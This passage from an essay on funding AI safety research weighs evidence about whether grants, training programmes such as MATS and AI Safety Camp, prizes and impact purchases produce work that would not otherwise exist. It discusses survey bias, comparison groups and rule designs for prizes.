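Sempere graded grants against expectations, so even a top grade doesn't show what the grantee would have done without the grant. In one of his two published examples, the LTFF gave Robert Miles $39,000 to make YouTube videos about alignment. His nine videos over the next two years averaged 107,000 views, up from about 20,000 before the grant, and Sempere put the cost at 7 cents a view. But Miles also received about $12,000 a year from Patreon, and probably some advertising income. If he would have made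 six of the nine videos anyway, and all nine were equally popular, each additional view cost 21 cents. Sempere allowed for the other income and thought even 30 cents would be cheap.

MATS, a training programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors and pays them a stipend, surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in 2024 and received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. It reported that 68% had published alignment research during or since the programme, most commonly as a LessWrong post, and that 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. About 10% said MATS had brought publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Only 8% thought it had made their publication much better.

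The 78% is hard to interpret because it combines "possibly" and "probably" answers. If "possibly" means a 30% chance that the publication would not exist without MATS, and "probably" means 75%, then between 23% and 59% of the publications exist because of MATS, depending on how many people gave each answer. The 78% also presumably covers only people who had published something. If so, it represents about 38 people, or roughly a quarter of the 157 or so alumni MATS was trying to reach.

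MATS gives its participants much more than money, so its effect is not the effect of a grant. One survey question helps isolate the effect of the stipend, which was $4,800 a month in summer 2023. Thirty percent of alumni said they would have taken part without it, so paying them did not change whether they attended. Thomas-Walters infers that they would probably have gone into alignment research anyway. Their answer doesn't show that, since someone may be glad to work unpaid alongside a good mentor and still give up when working alone.

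Participants' accounts of what they would otherwise have done are more useful. In summer 2023, MATS found that 50% of participants might have done research independently, 46% might have studied on their own, and 41% might have worked at a technology company. (People could choose several answers.) The following winter, MATS reported 24% for independent alignment research without a mentor and 21% for working at a technology company outside alignment. More of the winter group were students, which may explain some of the difference.

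The stipend probably added few research hours for people who would have done independent research anyway, although a mentor may have made those hours more productive. MATS had no comparison group of rejected applicants to check these answers against.

### Careers that began with early support

Holton and Yagudin (2024), in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, tried to count people who would not otherwise have become AI safety researchers. AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into teams with a mentor for a few weeks, so the review is evidence about early support in general, not about cash. Of the 101 participants they traced from three online camps, 21 first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting the camp project and its sequels. They then excluded people who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight.

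From this they estimated, with 70% confidence, that 5–10% of participants became researchers because of the camp. The camp costs $60,000 to $300,000 a year for about 100 participants, so each additional researcher would cost it between $6,000 and $60,000. For comparison, the LTFF's grants for building research skills averaged $53,000 for a year. The camp's figure excludes the new researcher's later pay.

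The step from 21 people to eight is the weak point. An experienced machine learning researcher might have needed the camp to switch to safety, while a complete beginner who had already sought out an AI safety camp might well have published within a few years anyway. A comparison group would show how common each case is. If 15 of 101 similar people who missed the camp had also started publishing, the camp would account for only six of the 21. Sam Holton, the main evaluator, had expected to find almost nobody whose path had changed and was surprised to find several clear examples.

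Grantees sometimes attribute their move into AI safety to something other than the grant. Scott Alexander gave Michael Sklar a grant for software to check the design of drug trials. According to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* (2025), Sklar's team switched to AI safety after the release of GPT-4 changed their view of how soon powerful AI would arrive. He later worked at Anthropic and then returned to open research. A count of grantees who went into AI safety would include Sklar, even though he credits GPT-4 with the change. The grant may still have helped by keeping together a team that could switch.

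Another ACX grantee, a graduate student, needed money to travel to interviews for professorships. They received an offer, and by 2025 were leading AI safety research at a university. Whether the grant mattered would be easier to test here than in most cases, because the student could say which interviews they would have missed without it and whether one of those led to the offer.

Luca De Leo, who received money to get started in AI safety, told Astral Codex Ten that he was 90% sure applying for it was "the most pivotal thing I'll ever do". A year later, he had an internship at an AI charity incubator. He may be right, but a year is too short to show whether his career in the field will last.

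The latest MATS survey, from the third quarter of 2025, covers careers but can't isolate the programme's effect on them. MATS received 123 replies and could assign 106 to a recent cohort. In every cohort, at least 83% of respondents were counted as working at an AI safety organisation, but the survey's written summary gives a range of 50% to 80% or more, so the definition is unclear. Of the 20 people from the three oldest cohorts in the table, 85% had published since, compared with about 36% of those from the two newest, who had had less time to do so.

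When people were asked what MATS had done for them, 32 mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from a mentor. These benefits differ in value to the field. Better skills can improve the research that gets done. A stronger CV may mainly decide which of two good applicants gets a job, though it also helps the employer choose between them with less effort.

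### Who replies, and what they hope for

| Review | People or grants covered | Response rate | Who judged | Question about what would have happened otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sempere, 2021 | 23 grants | no survey | Sempere | none |
| Astral Codex Ten, 2022 | 33 published scores | not given | grantees | none |
| Holton and Yagudin, survey | 24 people | about 10% | alumni | whether the camp was pivotal |
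| Holton and Yagudin, tracking | 101 people | no survey | evaluators | inferred from earlier research |
| MATS, 2024 | 72 people | 46% | alumni | whether their publication would exist |
| MATS, 2025 | 123 people | not given | alumni | what MATS had contributed |

Missing replies can change a survey's result about tenfold. Four of the 24 people who answered the AI Safety Camp survey said the camp was pivotal in starting them on alignment research. If the 24 were typical, the camp converted 17% of participants, at $3,600 to $18,000 per person converted. If it converted none of the people who didn't reply, the rate was four in 249, or 1.6%, and the cost per person converted was $37,500 to about $188,000. This is why Holton and Yagudin relied more on tracking people through public records.

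Grantees who don't reply haven't necessarily failed. Of the first 24 projects in the 2025 ACX list, six sent no new report. Five of those had scored themselves three years earlier, averaging 6.4, compared with 6.7 for the others. Five projects are too few to prove much, and they may have done badly since. Many grantees also told Alexander that his request had gone to their spam folders.

Some grantees reply but don't want a public record. Bergal and colleagues report that 52 of their 327 grantees (16%) asked the fund not to publish a report about them, so an outside reviewer would miss them from the start.

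The hope of more money biases grantees' answers in their own favour. Several of the 2022 ACX reports asked for further funding, and Alexander collected the 2025 reports while considering a third round. But one neuroscience researcher gave himself 1 out of 10 in 2022 because he had not started, and he later returned the money.

Organisations have the same incentive. AI Safety Camp commissioned its own assessment, and its organisers could comment before publication. Two directors of the firm that did the assessment were camp alumni, but Holton, who carried out the investigation independently, had no such connection. In an audit of 17 AI safety training programmes, Thomas-Walters found that only two had published the response rate behind their claims and none had published a comparison group. LASR Labs reported that 90% of its alumni work in AI safety or security, but only in recruitment posts,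 and the Talos Fellowship gave its figure of 70% only in an appeal for donations. According to Ryan Kidd of MATS, Coefficient Giving has done detailed studies of MATS, but it has not released them.

Striking success stories can mislead donors even when they are true. MATS quotes Marius Hobbhahn, the head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, as saying that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". AI Safety Camp's organisers also count two of Apollo's founders among their alumni. Both programmes may have been necessary, so a donor who adds up their claims may count Apollo twice. Donors also can't learn much from one founder about the other 445 people MATS had trained by then.

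Survey averages can also badly understate what a programme achieved. MATS staff found it plausible that the best one to five participants in a cohort account for most of its impact, and a survey could miss one of them.

### What to record before the decision

A better follow-up would start with the application form. The funder could ask each applicant what she will do over the next six months if it turns her down, how many hours a week she will still spend on safety research, how long her savings will last, and which other grants or jobs she has applied for. It could also ask for a copy of any draft, so that a reviewer can later see how much of the work was done after the grant. The funder could hide these answers from its managers until they have decided whether to fund her, so that she has no reason to exaggerate.

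The funder could then check the stated plans against what refused applicants did. Suppose 40 of them had written that they would stop doing research, but 15 published something on AI safety in the next 18 months without other funding. This would put *s* for people who give this answer nearer 0.38 than zero. With *p* at 0.8 and no other funder available, a $40,000 grant to such a person would cost about $94,000 per additional work instead of $50,000. The best estimate would come from applicants who nearly got funded, since weaker applicants may be less likely to finish their work.

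Contacting rejected applicants need not cost much. One reader suggested that Astral Codex Ten ask people it had turned down whether their projects had progressed anyway. A commenter on Thomas-Walters' audit proposed paying rejected applicants $50 each to fill in a survey. At that rate, hearing from all 612 people whom Alexander turned down in 2025 would cost $30,600. Thomas-Walters would instead rely mainly on public records, checking who works full time on AI safety 18 months after the decision and who has published. She recommends asking for applicants' consent on the application form. Others in the discussion advised programmes to define success in advance and to have the results classified by someone who doesn't know which applicants were accepted.

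MATS already has a suitable comparison group in its waiting list. For its summer 2026 programme, it had about 2,200 applicants, made about 120 offers and put about 63 more people on the waiting list (MATS, 2026). If MATS compared the waiting list with the 60 people it had most narrowly accepted, it could reliably detect a difference of about 25 percentage points in the share who later work in the field. With four such cohorts, it could detect a difference of about 13 points. The effect would look smaller if people on the waiting list later got a place or joined a similar programme.

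Kidd objected to a different proposal, choosing participants by lottery. Mentors volunteer their time and want to pick the strongest people, and he thought AI was advancing too quickly to use a cohort for an experiment whose results would take 6 to 18 months. Studying past applicants avoids those problems. Someone who had worked on ML4Good, another training programme, raised a harder problem, which was that the programme exists mainly for its best three participants, and a comparison of applicants near the cutoff would leave them out. Thomas-Walters replied that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help.

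Selectors may not be able to identify these people in advance. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior researchers. The two who did best had at first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". If future stars are that hard to spot, some will fall just above the cutoff and some just below. The ML4Good commenter, however, could not recall anyone from the lowest-rated tenth of those admitted turning out to be among the best.

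## Should a funder pay only for work that would not otherwise exist?

With better follow-up, a funder could learn how much of its money had gone to work that was already under way, but not whether it should have withheld that money. Readers of LessWrong argued about this in April 2018, after the second round of the AI Alignment Prize gave its top award of $5,000 to the 67-page paper by Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter.

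The commenter who objected thought the prize was meant to fund work that would not have happened otherwise. On that view the award achieved nothing, because the paper would have come out anyway, and the $5,000 could have gone to someone who needed it to get started. Paying established people may also keep some newcomers out of a field, as it seems to have discouraged some readers from entering this prize.

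### What the unspent money would have bought

A reply, presumably by Paul Christiano, who had put up the prize money, gave a different aim. He wanted good alignment work to be funded consistently and the people who do it to have plenty of money. Refusing to pay for work already under way, he argued, would save money only in the sense that he would have it instead of an alignment researcher.

But Christiano did have other uses for the money. In August 2017, three months before the prize opened, he planned to give independent researchers about $120,000, at $10,000 for each month of full-time work (*Funding for alignment research*, Christiano 2017). At that rate, the prize's $60,000 would have bought six months of research. If a prizewinning piece takes six weeks, and half of what grantees write would have appeared anyway, six months yields two additional works. By Scott Garrabrant's and Vanessa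 Kosoy's accounts, the prize also led to two. On these assumptions, which are guesses, the prize did about as well as grants would have, even if all the other awards went to work that would have appeared anyway.

When the prize ended, someone asked what Christiano would do with the money he was saving. Vladimir Slepnev, one of the organisers, answered other parts of the question but not that one, so it is hard to say whether closing the prize moved money to a better use.

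Christiano's reply doesn't depend on anyone changing their behaviour if the aim is to give researchers what they deserve, but if the aim is to get more research, people would have to enter the field or stay in it because they expect to be paid. Evidence for this would be researchers who turned down other jobs because of the prize, or winners who stayed in alignment longer than entrants who narrowly lost. An average award of about $3,500 would have paid for roughly a third of a month at Christiano's own rate, so this prize alone probably kept few people in the field.

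### If winners had to show that the prize mattered

Christiano's other objection was that winners would feel they had to make the prize look decisive. This would happen once entrants noticed what the rule rewards, even without any long-term change in the field. Judges would then learn little from what winners told them.

If a funder pays only for work that would not otherwise exist, a researcher who has mostly finished a draft before a round opens has a reason to hide it or leave it unfinished until then. She also has a reason not to show anyone early versions, which would be especially bad for part-time researchers. In a comment welcoming a new contest, Oblinger guessed that for every researcher with full-time funding for AI safety, ten qualified people have new ideas but will probably never get such funding. He expected their work to take longer and to benefit from full-time researchers'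 feedback. He also noted that an earlier prize had accepted only unpublished work. A rule like that penalises anyone who posts a rough version to get feedback.

A funder could measure how much entrants change their answers when judges will see them. It could ask all entrants whether they would have done the work without the prize, after telling a random half that the judges will see their answers and the other half that they won't. If 80% of the first group and 40% of the second say the prize caused their work, about half of the first group's claims are probably a response to the rule.

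The person who had complained accepted that it is hard to select for work that would not otherwise exist without strange side effects, but thought this paper was clearly on the wrong side of any sensible line. One of the organisers asked how to phrase such a line. The answer was that it should stay unwritten, because contests should have few explicit rules and leave the rest to the judges' unstated judgement. That would make the rule harder to game. But another commenter pointed out that people have to trust the judges to choose mainly for usefulness. An entrant has little reason to trust them if she loses to a weaker paper because they privately decided that hers would have been written anyway.

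A funder could instead pay for the best work, ask winners privately what the prize had changed, and use their answers to redesign the contest rather than to choose the next winners. Entrants would then have less reason to lie. One commenter recommended a similar approach for people learning to forecast. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 30% likely happen 30% of the time. She could achieve this by forecasting a 30% chance of rain every day in a place where it rains on 30% of days, but her forecasts wouldn't help anyone tell which days will be wet. The commenter therefore suggested that trainees try to improve a score for overall accuracy, and treat poor calibration only as a sign of what to work on. A funder that took this approach might still learn that most of its budget had gone to work that would have existed anyway, and it would have to decide whether it was getting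 something else for the money.

### Payments meant for people who did not win

Some defenders of the award accepted that Everitt and Hutter may have done the same work without it, but expected the benefit to come from other people.

One of them thought the prize was partly meant to raise the prestige of useful work in AI safety, in which case it doesn't matter whether the winners needed the incentive. Greater prestige would produce additional work only if capable outsiders came to think better of the field and then did research in it. A funder could ask newcomers what first drew them in, and see whether they mention the prize as often as, say, a well-known paper or a friend. The AI Alignment Prize provides only conflicting anecdotes. Seeing who had won drew one reader in and put others off.

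In the discussion after the final round, a commenter argued for steady rewards. The commenter agreed that paying top researchers for work they would have done anyway is, by itself, a waste of money. But if a few people produce most of the value in a field, the people who could join them need time to see that the money is reliable and to build their skills, which might take more than a year. The commenter thought that anyone who expected newcomers to beat the best existing work within about six months must believe that alignment is quite tractable and that many people can do it. On this argument, organisers should commit in advance to paying prizes for a long time, so that people start on ideas that take six months to develop.

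This reply depends entirely on future behaviour. The AI Alignment Prize did not test it, because the organisers announced one round at a time and nobody in 2018 could count on prize money in 2019. A defender of steady rewards can always ask for another year, so a funder who promises three years of prizes should say at the start what would count as failure. The funder might expect more first-time entrants in the third year than in the first, and more entries that took months to write. If the number of first-time entrants fell every year, the promise would not be working. Even if the number rose, the funder would need to compare it with the number of newcomers to a similar research topic that had no prize, because the whole field might be growing.

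The commenter admitted that long commitments are expensive and put trust at risk. A funder that breaks one will find it harder to persuade people next time. Changing people's careers would also take large sums. Another participant suggested that prizes might start to work once a productive researcher could expect to live on them. Suppose ten researchers each need $60,000 a year and each award is worth $20,000. The prizes would have to total $600,000 a year, ten times what the AI Alignment Prize paid out in total. Each researcher would win three awards a year on average, but if the awards fell at random, a given researcher would still win one or none in about one year out of five. People with savings or a working partner could cope with that more easily.

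The same participant wanted to replace fixed rounds with a prize that pays whenever an advance is good enough. Authors would not have to wait for a round to open, but they would have a reason to split one result into three posts.

### Rules about who can win

One proposal for a successor was to run two prizes. The first would build prestige, like the famous awards in other fields. The second would support people who can't get funding. It would pay as soon as an entry or nomination reached a certain standard, minus any salary, grants or other prizes the author had already received for the work. Delaney, in *AI safety prizes* (31 July 2026), suggests a simpler restriction, limiting some alignment prizes to work done outside frontier AI companies. He argues that cash will motivate independent, academic and non-profit researchers more.

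Either rule relies on facts that a funder can at least try to check, so entrants don't have to explain what they would otherwise have done. But someone who is unpaid, or who doesn't work at an AI company, might have written the same paper without the prize. Suppose a $10,000 prize attracts four equally good papers. A researcher at an AI company would have written hers anyway. A university researcher wrote his only because of the prize. Two software engineers wrote theirs unpaid in the evenings, and only one of them would not have done so without the prize.

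| Rule | Authors who get $10,000 | Additional papers | Money per additional paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality alone | all four | 2 | $20,000 |
| No staff of AI companies | academic and both engineers | 2 | $15,000 |
| Existing pay deducted | both engineers | 1 | $20,000 |
| Only additional work, and judges know the truth | academic and one engineer | 2 | $10,000 |
| Only additional work, and every entrant tells a convincing story | all four | 2 | $20,000 |

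The deduction does badly here because the academic's salary for those weeks came to more than $10,000, so the academic would expect no payment and would not write the paper. The company rule does better, but only because the company researcher happened to be certain to write hers. If her draft had stalled, as Garrabrant's had, the funder would have lost the paper under that rule.

In the second round of the AI Alignment Prize, Delaney's restriction could have affected only the disputed paper. Everitt was the only winner the organisers listed at an AI company, DeepMind. Even his case is unclear, because they also listed him, like Hutter, at the Australian National University. Company staff might get round the rule by adding an outside co-author. Deducting pay would be even easier to game, because a salaried researcher could say she wrote the paper at weekends, and a grantee could say the grant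 was for something else. Deductions would also make grants less attractive, since every dollar of grant money for a piece of work would reduce the prize by a dollar.

### Small awards and support for beginners

The LessWrong team member who had lacked the time to enter suggested smaller prizes for good efforts that don't succeed. These might attract people who can spare a week. They might also give people who could do better a reason to submit rough work, as the participation award in the Cause Exploration Prizes did. Delaney also proposes paying for partial results and promising failures if the authors share what they found, because he worries that rivals for a large prize will keep their results secret and repeat each other's work. Authors who have to document what they tried would find it harder to pass off a few hours' work as a good attempt.

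After Alexander Turner described developing his idea in his spare time, another participant concluded that a prize for the best work was probably not the best use of money. The participant argued that beginners need gradual rewards, so a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring might do more. A subsidy would suit people who can't risk weeks of work on a contest. But the same participant had got into the subject by thinking about it for fun in spare moments, and so might well have collected the subsidy for something they were doing anyway. Some people would also sign up for the money without seriously planning to do research. Paying in small instalments, each in return for a page of notes, would limit the funder's losses.

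Someone else suggested a flat prize of a few thousand dollars that each person could win only once. Past winners could mentor newcomers and receive a slightly smaller sum whenever someone they mentored won. Participants acknowledged that entrants might name a friend as their mentor. A more basic objection was that most people able to mentor were already doing so, and that more mentoring would cut into their own research. But one researcher, evidently Kosoy since the offer concerned her research agenda, replied that she could probably spare about four hours a week but did not know how to tell the people who might want her help. A notice on the forum could have put those hours to use without a prize.

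### Buying the impact of finished work

Retroactive funding can prompt a piece of work only if its author expects to be paid. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Markets* describes the simplest version, in which a funder announces that it will reward good things it likes, and people who do them might get money later. Linsefors (2020), in *The Case for Impact Purchase*, argued for buying finished work as a complement to grants.

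In 2015, Paul Christiano and Katja Grace of AI Impacts offered $10,000, in ten rounds of $1,000, for completed projects that they thought would do significant long-term good. In return they received "certificates of impact". Christiano explained that anyone who does something good can publicly declare that they own a certificate for it and then sell it. He hoped that certificate prices would help funders with different priorities coordinate, because reasoning about each funder's influence is difficult and can lead them into pointless conflict.

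Christiano and Grace told sellers to accept an offer only if they would be willing to undo the project's benefits in exchange for the money. Sellers did not have to work out how well the money would be spent if they turned it down. If a researcher would give up all the good her post had done for $600, but not for less, her asking price is $600, or $300 for half of the post's impact. The buyers combined the asking prices with their own estimates of impact in an auction designed to make honesty the best policy. In a simple auction of this type, a competing offer sets the price. If that price is $400 for her half, she receives $400 whether she asked for $300 or $390, but if she asks for $450, she loses a sale she wanted.

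In *explaining impact purchases*, Kuhn reported that he had sold 50% of the impact of a literature review on donation matching in the first round. He told readers they should now consider the review only half as much of a good deed on his part.

Asking sellers whether they would undo a project shows how much they value its results, not whether the money made the project happen. Kuhn had finished his review before he sold half of it. Someone who wrote a post for fun and doesn't care who owns the credit would set a very low price, and the buyer would be paying for work that needed no payment. Buyers also can't check whether a seller really would undo a project, and a dishonest seller could exaggerate its effects or sell the same share twice. The scheme offered only $1,000 a round in total, so few people can have planned their year around it.

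A critic of impact purchases asked how people are supposed to live if they are paid only after doing the work. Impact markets bring in investors to deal with this. An investor might pay a researcher $5,000 now for half of a possible $20,000 award, and would make money on average if the researcher's chance of winning were above 50%. This could help a researcher with no savings if an investor believes in her. But an investor can lose no more than the stake, however much harm a project does, and so has a reason to back projects that will turn out either very good or very bad. One proposed remedy is to pay according to how good a project looked at the start. A commenter replied that investors would still buy if they thought the judges might get that wrong.

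### Paying later in 2026

Delaney also favours paying afterwards. He argues that predicting who will make a breakthrough is difficult, that applicants know things about their own chances that they can't easily prove, and that a funder who waits pays only for work that turned out to be valuable. His case rests on choosing better work, since he notes that a prize will not necessarily have caused the work that wins it. He is most optimistic about targets that a funder can specify and check, such as hardware for verifying how a data centre uses its computing power. He is pessimistic about specifying a solution to alignment in that much detail. Most independent alignment researchers would therefore depend on panels of experts to judge their work. Experts have little time, and entrants can learn to cater to their tastes.

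He also argues that waiting may more than double the value of donors' money if their investments are growing very quickly. A reader objected that this is true only if the funder expects a higher return than the researcher does. If the funder's money grows at a yearly rate *f* and the researcher discounts money a year away at a rate *s*, then

value to the researcher of waiting a year, relative to payment now = (1 + *f*) ÷ (1 + *s*)

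If *f* is 100%, a funder can offer $20,000 next year in place of $10,000 today. A researcher who could also double her money in a year would find the two offers equally attractive. A researcher with rent to pay might value money next year at only a third of money now, which makes *s* 200%. To her, the $20,000 prize would be worth a third less than $10,000 today, and she can't be sure of winning it. Delaney recognises that some people will be too poor or too cautious to work for a later prize, and suggests combining prizes with money up front.

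Another reader proposed a $1 billion fund to reward whoever most helped things go well in each of ten years. Each year's contributions would go before ten juries, one a year, and each jury would award $10 million. Repeated judging would make it harder to win with work that looks impressive only at first. But the first payment would come a year after the work, so the scheme would mainly attract people and organisations that already had an income.

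Delaney posted his essay on the Effective Altruism Forum as OscarD, and a commenter named Austin replied on 3 August 2026 that people who like prizes underestimate how much depends on finding entrants. Besides publicising a contest, organisers can approach likely entrants, make it easy to take part, invite short expressions of interest and give fast feedback. Austin thought a large prize pool mattered much less. In his view, Astral Codex Ten's book review contest is very good at finding talented writers, while Open Philanthropy's highly paid contests, including the Cause Exploration Prizes, were not that good. These are one person's impressions of quality, and they don't show what any of the entrants would have written without the contests. Chris Leong added a few days later that money can help a new prize gain prestige.

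Seeking out entrants may also be a better way to get additional work than screening the winners, because an organiser can choose whom to approach. She can ask ten people with unfinished drafts what is holding them up, and find out before she spends anything whether they need a deadline, a reader or a month's pay. They would have little reason to exaggerate if she has not yet offered them money. But she will probably miss people she has never heard of, and she may not have time for the conversations.
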